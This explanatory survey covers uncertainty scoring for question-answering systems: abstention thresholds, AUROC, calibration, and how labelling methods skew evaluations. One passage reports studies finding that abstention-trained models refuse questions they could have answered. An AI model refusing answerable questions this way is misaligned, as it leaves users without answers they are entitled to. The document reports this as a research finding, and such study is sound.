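# Using uncertainty scores to decide when a question answering system should abstain and which model to use

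## What an uncertainty score is and what it can be used for

Most question answering systems now run on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many also search a document collection first and give the model the passages they find. These systems make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. An uncertainty score is a number assigned to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Some authors use "uncertainty" for the spread of all the answers the model might have given and "confidence" for how strongly the model favors one particular answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2025) notes this distinction but, like most of the field, treats uncertainty as a lack of confidence. Confidence is easier to reason with because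 a higher value is better.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) gives the example question "Who sings Does He Love Me with Reba?" The right answer is Linda Davis. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, gave that answer when its prompt contained a passage about the song. With a passage about a later album of duets, it answered Trisha Yearwood.

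Suppose a system answers "Trisha Yearwood" with a confidence of 0.35. In abstention, the system compares this score with a threshold, say 0.6, and replies "I don't know" because the score is lower. In escalation, also called a cascade, it makes the same comparison but sends the question to a stronger and more expensive model. In answer selection, several models answer the question and the system returns the answer with the highest confidence. If two other models answered "Ronnie Dunn" with 0.30 and "Linda Davis" with 0.80, it would return "Linda Davis". Answer selection requires scores that are comparable across models, whereas abstention and escalation only compare a score with a fixed number.

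### How an answer gets its correctness label

Testing an uncertainty score requires knowing which answers were right. The simplest way to label correctness is exact match, used by Soudani and colleagues, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one of the reference answers. Exact match is repeatable, but it can reject correct answers. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata point out that "5" will not match "five". Measures of word overlap such as ROUGE and BLEU give partial credit, but someone then has to choose how much overlap makes an answer right. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that ROUGE and BLEU disagree substantially with each other and with judge models.

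A judge model is a second language model that marks the system's answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same, yes or no. The remaining option is to ask people. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had four annotators label each of 450 answers and found that judge models agreed with them better than the other automatic measures did. People don't fully agree with each other either. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) measured agreement between two annotators using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

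Human labels are rare. Of 67 papers that Ilia and Aziz surveyed, 26 used a judge model, 14 used exact or fuzzy matching, and six used people. Of the 61 with automatic labels, 14 checked them against human judgement.

Labelling errors matter more when they aren't random, and Santilli and colleagues show that they often aren't. Some scores give long answers low confidence, and some word-overlap methods label long answers as wrong, so the score and the label agree because of the answer's length rather than its correctness. To check this, they used answer length alone as a score. It did fairly well against word-overlap labels but came last when judge models labelled the answers.

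### The main kinds of score

The score that takes the least extra computation uses probabilities the model already produces while writing the answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to the token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.648. Because the product shrinks with every added token, many papers average the log-probabilities per token instead. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) says this has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. Training a model to follow instructions can make these probabilities less informative. In tests on up to 20 models, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models tend to put nearly all their probability on a single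 option, whether or not it is correct.

A low token probability can also reflect doubt about the wording rather than the answer. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to separate the two. The system samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same, which it tests by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. It then adds the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c) and computes the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which is low when one meaning dominates. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three separate answers and 0.33 if the two Paris answers are merged. Farquhar and colleagues add a discrete version that replaces the probabilities with the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the text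 of the answers.

The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. A more serious limit is that a model that makes the same mistake every time has low entropy, so its wrong answers can look reliable. Answers can also vary because a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compared questions that have one correct answer with questions that have six. Between the two sets, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while an entropy-based confidence score fell from 71.6 to 65.6.

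Agreement among samples is a simpler score. The system fixes its main answer, samples more answers, and reports the share that match. If the main answer is "Linda Davis" and seven of ten further samples match it, the score is 0.7. This score applies to a single answer, whereas semantic entropy applies to the question. Soudani and colleagues adapt the idea to systems that search and reason in several steps. They disturb the process at a random point, for instance by paraphrasing a search query or prompting the model to treat earlier results as unhelpful, and count how often the final answer stays the same, so the score also reflects uncertainty from the search. Müller and colleagues compared four methods on long answers and found that plain agreement was the best calibrated.

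P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model the question and its answer, offered "(A) True" and "(B) False", and used the probability of "(A)" as the score. Showing the model several of its other samples first improved the score, especially for short answers. Where a model's token probabilities are hidden, Farquhar and colleagues ask the model ten times whether its answer is true and use the share of yeses. The evidence on P(True) is mixed. Müller and colleagues found no meaningful relation to correctness on long scientific answers, and several models gave nearly every answer a score close to 1.0. Soudani and colleagues, working with short factual answers, found it second best of 14 methods at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The tasks differ enough that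 both results may well hold.

Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. It works with any model, but it's often a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Müller and colleagues found that models repeatedly gave a few high values that bore no meaningful relation to accuracy, though some models trained for reasoning did better. Comparisons between stated confidence and token probability are also sensitive to how the probabilities are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers, stated confidences and labels fixed, and changed only the context in which they read the token probabilities. This changed the difference in calibration error between the two scores by 0.287, nearly as much as the difference itself, which was 0.304.

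Trained probes learn from labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the model's final hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token, to predict whether the answer would be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model, with an extra output, to estimate the probability that it would answer correctly. This estimate is available before the model writes anything, so a system could use it to skip questions the model would probably get wrong. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata leave the answering model unchanged and train a small separate model to predict how useful each retrieved passage is. They use the highest prediction as the confidence score. Trained probes are less reliable on unfamiliar material. The one from Farquhar and colleagues performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

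| Score | Access to the model | Text generated per question | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | The answer only | None |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text alone in the discrete version | The answer and usually about ten samples | None |
| Agreement | Text alone | The answer and usually about ten samples | None |
| P(True) | Probability of one token, or repeated yes/no replies | The answer and one short reply; more if the prompt includes samples | None, or a few examples in the prompt |
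| Stated confidence | Text alone | The answer and a number | None |
| Trained probe | Usually hidden states | The answer only, or nothing | A training set |

Every row needs labels again once a threshold is involved. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) explains that choosing a threshold to meet a target requires its own labelled set.

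### Ranking, calibration and comparability

A score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is calibrated if confidence matches how often answers are right, so about 80% of the answers given 0.8 are right. It is comparable across models if 0.8 from one model means the same as 0.8 from another. A score can have some of these properties without the others.

Halving every score from a well-calibrated system leaves the ranking of its answers unchanged but ruins the calibration. Conversely, a system that is right 70% of the time and attaches 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank its answers. Real scores can come close to either extreme. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their predictor on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, it reached an AUROC of 0.928. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher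 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would get. Training that included arithmetic reduced it to 0.042. Müller and colleagues show the opposite case, in which scores with no meaningful relation to correctness had a lower calibration error than scores with a clear one. A model that is usually right and always very confident will look calibrated on average, even if its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

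Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to the raw P(True) scores of 500 labelled answers and uses it to turn each score into a better probability. Because the curve always rises, it can't change the order of the answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) shows the practical consequence for multiple-choice questions in African languages. A model could answer only 7.6% of them while keeping to the error rate it had in English, and recalibration that kept the ranking did not raise that share.

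Testing each model alone can't show whether scores are comparable between models. Suppose model A scores its right answers 0.97 and its wrong ones 0.90, while model B scores its right answers 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.40. Each ranks its own answers perfectly, but choosing the answer with the higher score always selects A's, even when A is wrong and B is right. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) describes this problem in systems that combine several language models, and has every model score every candidate, keeping the one with the highest average. Calibrating each model separately also helps, because a score of 0.8 then means an 80% chance of being right, whichever model gave it. But calibration isn't enough by itself. If A always reports 0.6 and B always reports 0.8, and both are calibrated, selection returns B's answer every time and gains nothing over using B alone. Different kinds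 of score are even harder to compare because, as Ilia and Aziz note, many don't lie in the same interval.

The property to look for depends on the decision. Abstention needs good ranking, and nothing more if the threshold is tuned on labelled data from similar questions. It also needs calibration when the threshold is meant as a probability, such as "answer only if at least 80% likely to be right". Escalation also needs good ranking, and calibration matters when the rule weighs the price of the stronger model against the chance of an error. Answer selection needs scores that are comparable across models and that rank each model's answers well enough to separate the good from the bad.

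### Direct and extrinsic evaluation

Direct evaluation compares the scores with the correctness labels, most often by AUROC. Extrinsic evaluation uses the scores to make a decision in a larger task and measures how well the system performs that task. Soudani and colleagues do both. They compute AUROC on 500 questions from each of three datasets, then use the scores to decide when a system should abstain and which of five systems' answers to return.

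Kadavath and colleagues write that AUROC "captures discriminative power but is indifferent to calibration". When AUROC is computed separately for each model, it also doesn't measure whether scores are comparable across models. An extrinsic test can reveal poor calibration and poor comparability, but its result also depends on the threshold, the models and the questions. For example, even a perfect score can't improve answer selection if every candidate answer is wrong, and a system with a good score but a badly chosen threshold will abstain too often or too rarely.

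### Refusals without a score and questions without an answer

A system can also decline to answer without using a score. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), describes work that replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trains the model on the result. Several of the studies it covers found that such training makes models too cautious, so that they refuse questions they could have answered. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also examines the alternative, which leaves the answering model unchanged and shows its answer only if a separate score exceeds a threshold. An operator can change this threshold without retraining anything. A refusal alone also provides no score to compare with another model's.

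Wen and colleagues trace reasons to decline to the question, the model's knowledge, or human values, as when a request is unsafe. Values seldom matter for a plain factual question. The model may lack the knowledge to answer it, as Gemma2-9B did when it named Trisha Yearwood, or the question may have no answer. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata include a dataset of unanswerable questions, RefuNQ, which are about things that do not exist. Escalating to a stronger model is sensible when the first model lacks the knowledge. When the question is about something nonexistent, a stronger model costs more and cannot answer it either, so every model in the chain should abstain. Confidence may be a poor guide here, and Wen and colleagues warn that answerability is hard to capture in terms of a model's confidence. Not all test sets include unanswerable questions. Farquhar and colleagues chose a version of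 the SQuAD reading dataset that leaves them out.

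## Measuring a score directly with AUROC

If every right answer in a labelled set is paired with every wrong answer, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The ten questions below, which later sections reuse, are few enough to calculate it by hand.

| Question | Confidence | Label | Wrong answers with lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 5 |
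| 2 | 0.90 | right | 5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | wrong | |
| 4 | 0.80 | right | 4 |
| 5 | 0.70 | right | 4 |
| 6 | 0.60 | wrong | |
| 7 | 0.50 | right | 3 |
| 8 | 0.40 | wrong | |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | |

Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. The other four pairs come from two overconfident mistakes. The wrong answer to question 3 ranks above three right answers, and the wrong answer to question 6 ranks above one.

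For n₁ right answers i and n₀ wrong answers j, with s for confidence, the general formula is

AUROC = (1 / n₁n₀) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½ · 1(sᵢ = sⱼ) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half a win, so a system that gives every answer 0.7 gets 0.5, the same as chance. Ties are common with scores that take only a few values, such as agreement among ten samples.

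AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For each threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers scoring at or above it against the share of wrong answers scoring at or above it. A threshold of 0.70 keeps four of the five right answers and one of the five wrong ones, which gives the point (0.2, 0.8). The area under the curve is again 0.84.

### Why researchers use it

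Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which is why Soudani and colleagues describe it as "threshold-free". Researchers can therefore use it to compare scores on different scales, such as a probability between 0 and 1 and an entropy with no fixed upper limit.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the share of right answers, as long as any added answers get the same confidences as the old ones. If every wrong answer in the table appeared twice, right answers would fall from a half to a third of the set, but they would win 42 of 50 pairs, which is still 0.84. Different models usually give their wrong answers different confidences, so their AUROCs can differ for reasons other than the quality of the score. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested several scores on three sizes of Gemma2, and every score had its highest AUROC on the smallest model, which made the most errors, so a high AUROC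 can come from a weak model whose mistakes are easy to spot.

AUROC's third advantage is that there is a standard significance test for comparing two scores on the same questions, published by Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues in 1988. As *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, the test divides the difference between the two AUROCs by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. A value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

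We can calculate the standard error from the same pairs. In the table, the five right answers beat shares of 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 of the wrong answers, and the five wrong answers lose to shares of 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1 of the right ones. The variances of these two lists are 0.028 and 0.068. We divide each variance by five, the number of answers in its list, and add the results to get 0.0192. The standard error is the square root of this sum, 0.14. An AUROC of 0.84 with a standard error this large is barely distinguishable from a much worse one, so the ten questions used here to illustrate the calculation are too few to evaluate a score.

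To compare two scores, the test makes these lists for each score and measures how they vary together. A set of questions that happens to suit one score will often suit the other, and accounting for this usually reduces the standard error of the difference. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* states that the test assumes both models are fixed before testing and the test cases are an independent random sample from the population of interest. Testing a trained probe on its own training questions would violate these assumptions.

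Soudani and colleagues applied the test to each of their 15 combinations of system and dataset. Their own score had a significantly higher AUROC than P(True) in eight combinations, and than reasoning consistency in 11. Reasoning consistency cuts the system's reasoning off at random points and checks whether the regenerated answer stays the same. For one system, ReSearch, a lead of 3.5 percentage points over reasoning consistency was significant on the PopQA dataset, while a lead of 4.5 points on Musique wasn't. This is probably because ReSearch got about 193 of the 500 PopQA questions right but only about 83 on Musique. Having few right answers, or few wrong ones, increases the standard error of AUROC, though the share of right answers doesn't shift AUROC itself.

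The bootstrap can also estimate the standard error of the difference between two AUROCs. The statistics package *pROC* resamples the original cases with replacement, recomputes both AUROCs and their difference, and repeats this 2,000 times by default. The standard deviation of those differences is the standard error. Many papers instead report a bootstrap error for each AUROC separately, which is less informative for comparing them. For example, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on psychology questions. The model's stated confidence over eight samples had an AUROC of 0.770 ± 0.011, while a combination of stated confidence and agreement over two samples had 0.782 ± 0.014. These errors aren't enough to determine whether the combination is better, because they don't show how strongly the two AUROCs are correlated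 across resamples.

### What a change of scale leaves unchanged

AUROC uses the confidences only to decide which of two is larger. For any strictly increasing function f, f(a) > f(b) exactly when a > b, so replacing every confidence s with f(s) leaves each term in the formula, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. For example, squaring the ten confidences turns 0.95 into about 0.90 and 0.20 into 0.04, but the right answer still has the higher confidence in 21 of the 25 pairs.

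The function has to rise everywhere, and some recalibration methods use functions that don't. Suppose someone replaces the six highest confidences in the table with 0.67, because four of those six answers are right, and the four lowest with 0.25, because one of those four is right. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, apart from rounding, but they create 11 ties between right and wrong answers, and AUROC falls to 0.70. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models and also found that replacing scores with the accuracy of their bin gave the lowest calibration error but made the ranking worse.

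Applying a rising function to the scores doesn't change their AUROC, so AUROC doesn't measure anything that such a function changes, such as the right place for a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the system in the table answers six questions and gets two wrong. If its scores are squared, the same threshold makes it answer four and get one wrong. The AUROC is 0.84 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two systems apart or to judge whether 0.6 is strict or lenient. Bakman and colleagues found that for most of the 19 scores they tested, a threshold chosen on labelled answers to one kind of question could miss its target on another.

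AUROC also doesn't show how many errors remain among the answers a system gives, because it doesn't depend on the share of right answers. If each wrong answer in the table appeared nine times, a threshold of 0.6 would let through four right answers and 18 wrong ones. 82% of the system's answers would then be wrong instead of 33%, but the AUROC would still be 0.84. A later section gives the formula that relates AUROC to risk and coverage, which needs the share of right answers as a separate input.

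Even with that share fixed, systems with equal AUROCs can rank their mistakes differently. Suppose a second system also gets five of the ten questions right, but its only misplaced mistake is ranked second, above four right answers. It also puts four pairs in the wrong order, so its AUROC is also 0.84.

| Questions answered | Errors, system in the table | Errors, second system |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 0 | 1 |
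| Top 6 | 2 | 1 |
| All 10 | 5 | 5 |

A cautious operator who answers only the two safest questions should prefer the first system, and one who answers six should prefer the second.

AUROC and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models that they also prompted to think step by step. With the reasoning models, the median share of correct items in the output was about 78% higher and calibration error was about 21% lower. But AUROC was about 11.6% lower, so choosing by AUROC alone would have favored the ordinary models, which made far more mistakes.

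Because of this invariance, separate AUROCs can't show whether two models' scores are comparable. Halving all of one model's confidences changes neither AUROC, but it can change which answer is selected. AUROC also mostly compares answers to different questions, whereas answer selection compares candidate answers to the same question. Amit and colleagues describe a similar problem in long outputs, such as a matrix with many entries. A score can have a high AUROC across a whole dataset because it gives high confidence to entries from easy problems and low confidence to entries from hard ones, yet fail to separate right from wrong entries within any single matrix. They therefore compute AUROC both across the dataset and within each output.

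### Random errors in the labels

The labels in the table have been correct so far, but in practice some labels are wrong. With ten questions, a single error has a large effect. Mistakenly marking question 1 wrong lowers the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.67, and mistakenly marking question 3 right raises it to 0.96.

In a large set, random errors largely cancel out, but they still pull AUROC toward 0.5. If each label has a probability p of being flipped, regardless of the score, and right and wrong answers are equally common, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* derives

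measured AUROC = true AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.84 becomes a measured 0.77. Amit and colleagues derive the same result differently and point out that good scores lose the most. A perfect score's AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.90, while that of a score at chance would stay at 0.5. At this error rate, a true gap of 0.05 between two scores also shrinks to 0.04.

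Random labeling errors don't give an advantage to any particular uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues prove that the expected ranking of the scores by AUROC stays correct if the errors are independent of the score given the true label and the labels are better than chance. A larger test set can then make up for the noise.

### Errors tied to answer length

A larger test set doesn't correct the measured AUROC when labelling errors are related to the score. Santilli and colleagues prove that measured AUROC is too high if a labelling method tends to mistakenly mark answers right when the score indicates high confidence and wrong when it indicates low confidence. The opposite pattern makes it too low. The size of the distortion differs between scores, so their ranking can change.

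Answer length is the best-documented cause. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score is usually F1, an average of the share of the system's answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. Suppose the reference is "Linda Davis" and the system answers "The singer who performs Does He Love Me with Reba is Linda Davis". The answer contains the whole reference, but only two of its 13 words match, so F1 is 0.27. With the common threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L marks this correct answer wrong. It would mark the incorrect answer "Linda Ronstadt" right, because one of its two words matches and F1 is 0.5.

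Sequence probability, the probability of the whole answer, also tends to be low for the 13-word answer, so the low value counts as detecting an error even though the answer has none.

Santilli and colleagues measured this with eight scores, seven labelling methods, four datasets and four models of about seven billion parameters. Changing only the labels changed the ranking of the scores, with especially large shifts for sequence probability, average token probability and trained probes. Rankings were more stable under labelling methods that agreed better with people. One of these methods was a version of ROUGE-L that counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer. Answer length doesn't affect it directly, but a model can exploit it by listing several wrong answers alongside the right one.

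*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two labelling methods on a larger scale. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of three datasets. The researchers labelled the answers separately with ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The results below are for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet are scores computed from the model's hidden states.

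| Score | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Average token probability (perplexity) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

When the judge's labels replace ROUGE-L, semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and average token probability drops from third to fifth. The two scores that led under ROUGE-L also correlated strongly with the length of Mistral's answers, at 0.80 for eRank and 0.89 for EigenScore. But ROUGE-L doesn't inflate every result. For Llama on trivia questions, semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.769 under ROUGE-L to 0.832 under the judge's labels.

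The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding information. AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. This is strong evidence that length alone can raise AUROC.

The evidence for the judge's labels comes from a smaller check, in which three annotators marked 200 of Mistral's answers. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.72 with the judge and 0.14 with ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE-L fails on ordinary answers. They still support using the judge where the methods conflict.

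In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of several sampled answers reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral with judge labels, close to semantic entropy at 0.732. Length did worse in the tests by Santilli and colleagues, where it came last under judge labels. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which limits how much length can vary, whereas the models in *The Illusion of Progress* often ignored instructions to be brief, and their wrong answers tended to be longer. Length can therefore carry information about correctness, and a score that correlates with length is a problem for evaluation only when the labelling errors also correlate with length.

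### Choosing the labelling method

If the ranking of scores depends on the labels, a researcher can make a favored score look better by choosing the labels, deliberately or not. *Addressing Pitfalls* measured how large this effect can be by recording how often each of 14 scores ranked in the top three across question answering tests, first using an average over several judges and then using whichever labelling method suited that score best. Thirteen of the 14 improved. Average token probability ranked in the top three in 12.5% of tests with the average over judges and in 44.4% with its best labelling method. The probability of the least likely token rose from 12.5% to 50%, and even answer length rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

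Some of the disagreement between labelling methods comes from details of the software. ROUGE-2 matches runs of two words, and BLEU matches runs of up to four. The same study found that widely used implementations of both return zero if either text is shorter than the longest run the metric matches. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so the software can mark an answer wrong even when it is identical to the reference.

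Judge models give better labels, but the labels still vary with the choice of model, the prompt and the random sampling of the judge's reply. With one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC reached 0.04, or roughly ±0.08 at 95% confidence, which is as large as many reported differences between scores. DeLong's test takes the labels as given, so its standard error doesn't include this variation. The proposed remedy is to compute AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further. Judging the answers for the whole study cost about $40 in paid model calls.

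Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model both to judge answers and to produce the uncertainty score, as could happen with P(True), because its mistakes in the two roles may coincide.

Tasks with only one possible correct output avoid the problem. Amit and colleagues use a program to generate such tasks, including matrix multiplication and DNA translation, so they know the answer in advance and can check each part by exact comparison. But these tasks differ from factual question answering. The ranking of scores on them matched the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, much better than the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. A score that does well on generated tasks still needs testing on the kind of questions it will be used for.

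Extrinsic tests have the same faults when they use the same labels. Suppose the answer to question 3 was right, but the labelling method rejected it because of its wording. The true AUROC is then 0.96 instead of 0.84. An abstention test with a threshold of 0.6 would count two mistakes in six answers, when the system made only one. For answer selection, Soudani and colleagues use exact match both to compute AUROC and to judge the selected answers, so a selector that happened to prefer short answers could look better without being right more often. When a direct and an extrinsic test share their labels, agreement between their results is not evidence that the labels are sound.

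## Setting the threshold for abstention

Setting an abstention threshold takes five steps. The operator states how serious a wrong answer would be, collects labelled questions like those the system will probably receive, uses them to choose the threshold, tests it on new questions, and keeps checking it once the system is running.

### The cost of a wrong answer

A common scoring rule gives a right answer 1 − t points, a wrong answer −t points and an abstention 0, where the operator chooses t between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

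p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

Answering therefore raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.8, a right answer adds 0.2 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.8, so one mistake cancels out four right answers.

To set the threshold t, the operator compares the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one with the result of abstaining. If a wrong answer does λ times as much harm as a right answer does good, then t = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 4 gives t = 0.8. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same rule as a scoring scheme, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Most benchmarks give zero for both a mistake and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. The paper recommends that ordinary benchmarks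 state the penalty in their instructions, as some national exams do.

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on the "reject option" in 1957 and 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes Chow's version, in which a classifier receives one penalty for a mistake and another for declining to predict. It should decline whenever the expected penalty for predicting is higher than the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for declining, it should decline when the chance of a mistake is above 20%, which is the rule above with t = 0.8.

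Averaging the score over all questions, including those the system declines, gives its utility:

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

Utility is positive only if the share of given answers that are correct is above t. A system that never answers has a utility of zero. The table shows the formula applied to the ten questions from the previous section.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Utility at t = 0.5 | Utility at t = 0.8 |
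|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Top five | 4 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Top two | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Of the three policies, answering the top five is best at t = 0.5 and answering the top two is best at t = 0.8. Four of the top five answers (80%) are right, so at t = 0.8 giving them is worth no more than abstaining.

Using t as the threshold works only if the score is calibrated. In the example, a system that compared the raw confidences with 0.8 would answer questions 1, 2 and 3, including the overconfident mistake on question 3, and its utility at t = 0.8 would be −0.04. A threshold of 0.90 would raise the utility to 0.04. The operator can find this threshold without recalibrating the score by choosing the one that gives the highest utility on the labelled questions.

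### Collecting the labelled questions

The labelled questions should come from the same source as the questions expected in use, and the system should answer them with the same model, prompt and document collection. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) adds that the rule for marking answers right or wrong must be set before calibration and not changed afterwards.

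Published studies choose the abstention threshold using modest numbers of questions. Soudani and colleagues used 100 per dataset, and Bakman and colleagues used 500. If the score itself needs fitting, that requires more labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which describes an abstention system for language models, splits its calibration data in half. It uses one half to fit the score and propose thresholds, and the other to check those thresholds.

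The labelled set also shows whether a target is realistic. Suppose the model gets a share μ of all questions wrong and the operator wants at most a share α of the given answers to be wrong. Even a perfect score, which withholds only wrong answers, must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. In the ten-question example, μ is 0.5, so a target of 0.2 requires abstaining on at least 37.5% of them, or four questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculated this minimum from the average error rates of five open models. For a 10% target it was 38% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 78% on NQ-Open. No choice of threshold can avoid these abstentions, and a real score will need more of them.

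### Four ways to choose

Besides maximizing utility at a stated t, there are four common ways to choose a threshold. On the ten questions they give different results.

| Rule | Setting | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | t = 0.8 | Top two |
| Minimum decision error | None | Top five or top seven |
| Fixed coverage | 50% | Top five |
| Target selective risk | At most 20% | Top five |
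| Statistical guarantee | Risk at most 20%, with 95% confidence | None |

Minimum decision error picks the threshold with the fewest bad decisions, counting both wrong answers given and right answers withheld. Answering the top five makes one of each, and answering the top seven gives two wrong answers and withholds no right ones, so both total two. Because both kinds count equally, this rule always picks the same threshold as maximizing utility at t = 0.5. It's a poor choice when a wrong answer is much worse than a withheld right one. Soudani and colleagues used a similar rule. They tried every threshold from 0.4 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, measured abstention accuracy and F1 (both defined in the next section), and found that all the scores they compared did best at 0.9.

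With fixed coverage, the operator decides what share of questions to answer and sets the threshold at the matching percentile of the confidence scores. This needs no correctness labels, and it suits a team that can review only a certain number of declined questions a day. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, withheld the TriviaQA answers with the highest semantic entropy. Accuracy rose from 84.4% to 86.0% when they withheld 5% of the answers, and to 92.6% when they withheld 25%. A threshold chosen this way also gives close to the intended coverage on similar questions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on one half of a test set and applied them to the other half, where the abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of its target on average. However, the error rate can still change when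 coverage is fixed.

The operator can instead set a target selective risk, which is the highest acceptable share of answers that are wrong, and choose the threshold that answers the most questions within it. This suits cases where nobody can quantify the loss from abstaining, or where, as Franc and colleagues note, the losses from mistakes and abstentions are measured in different units.

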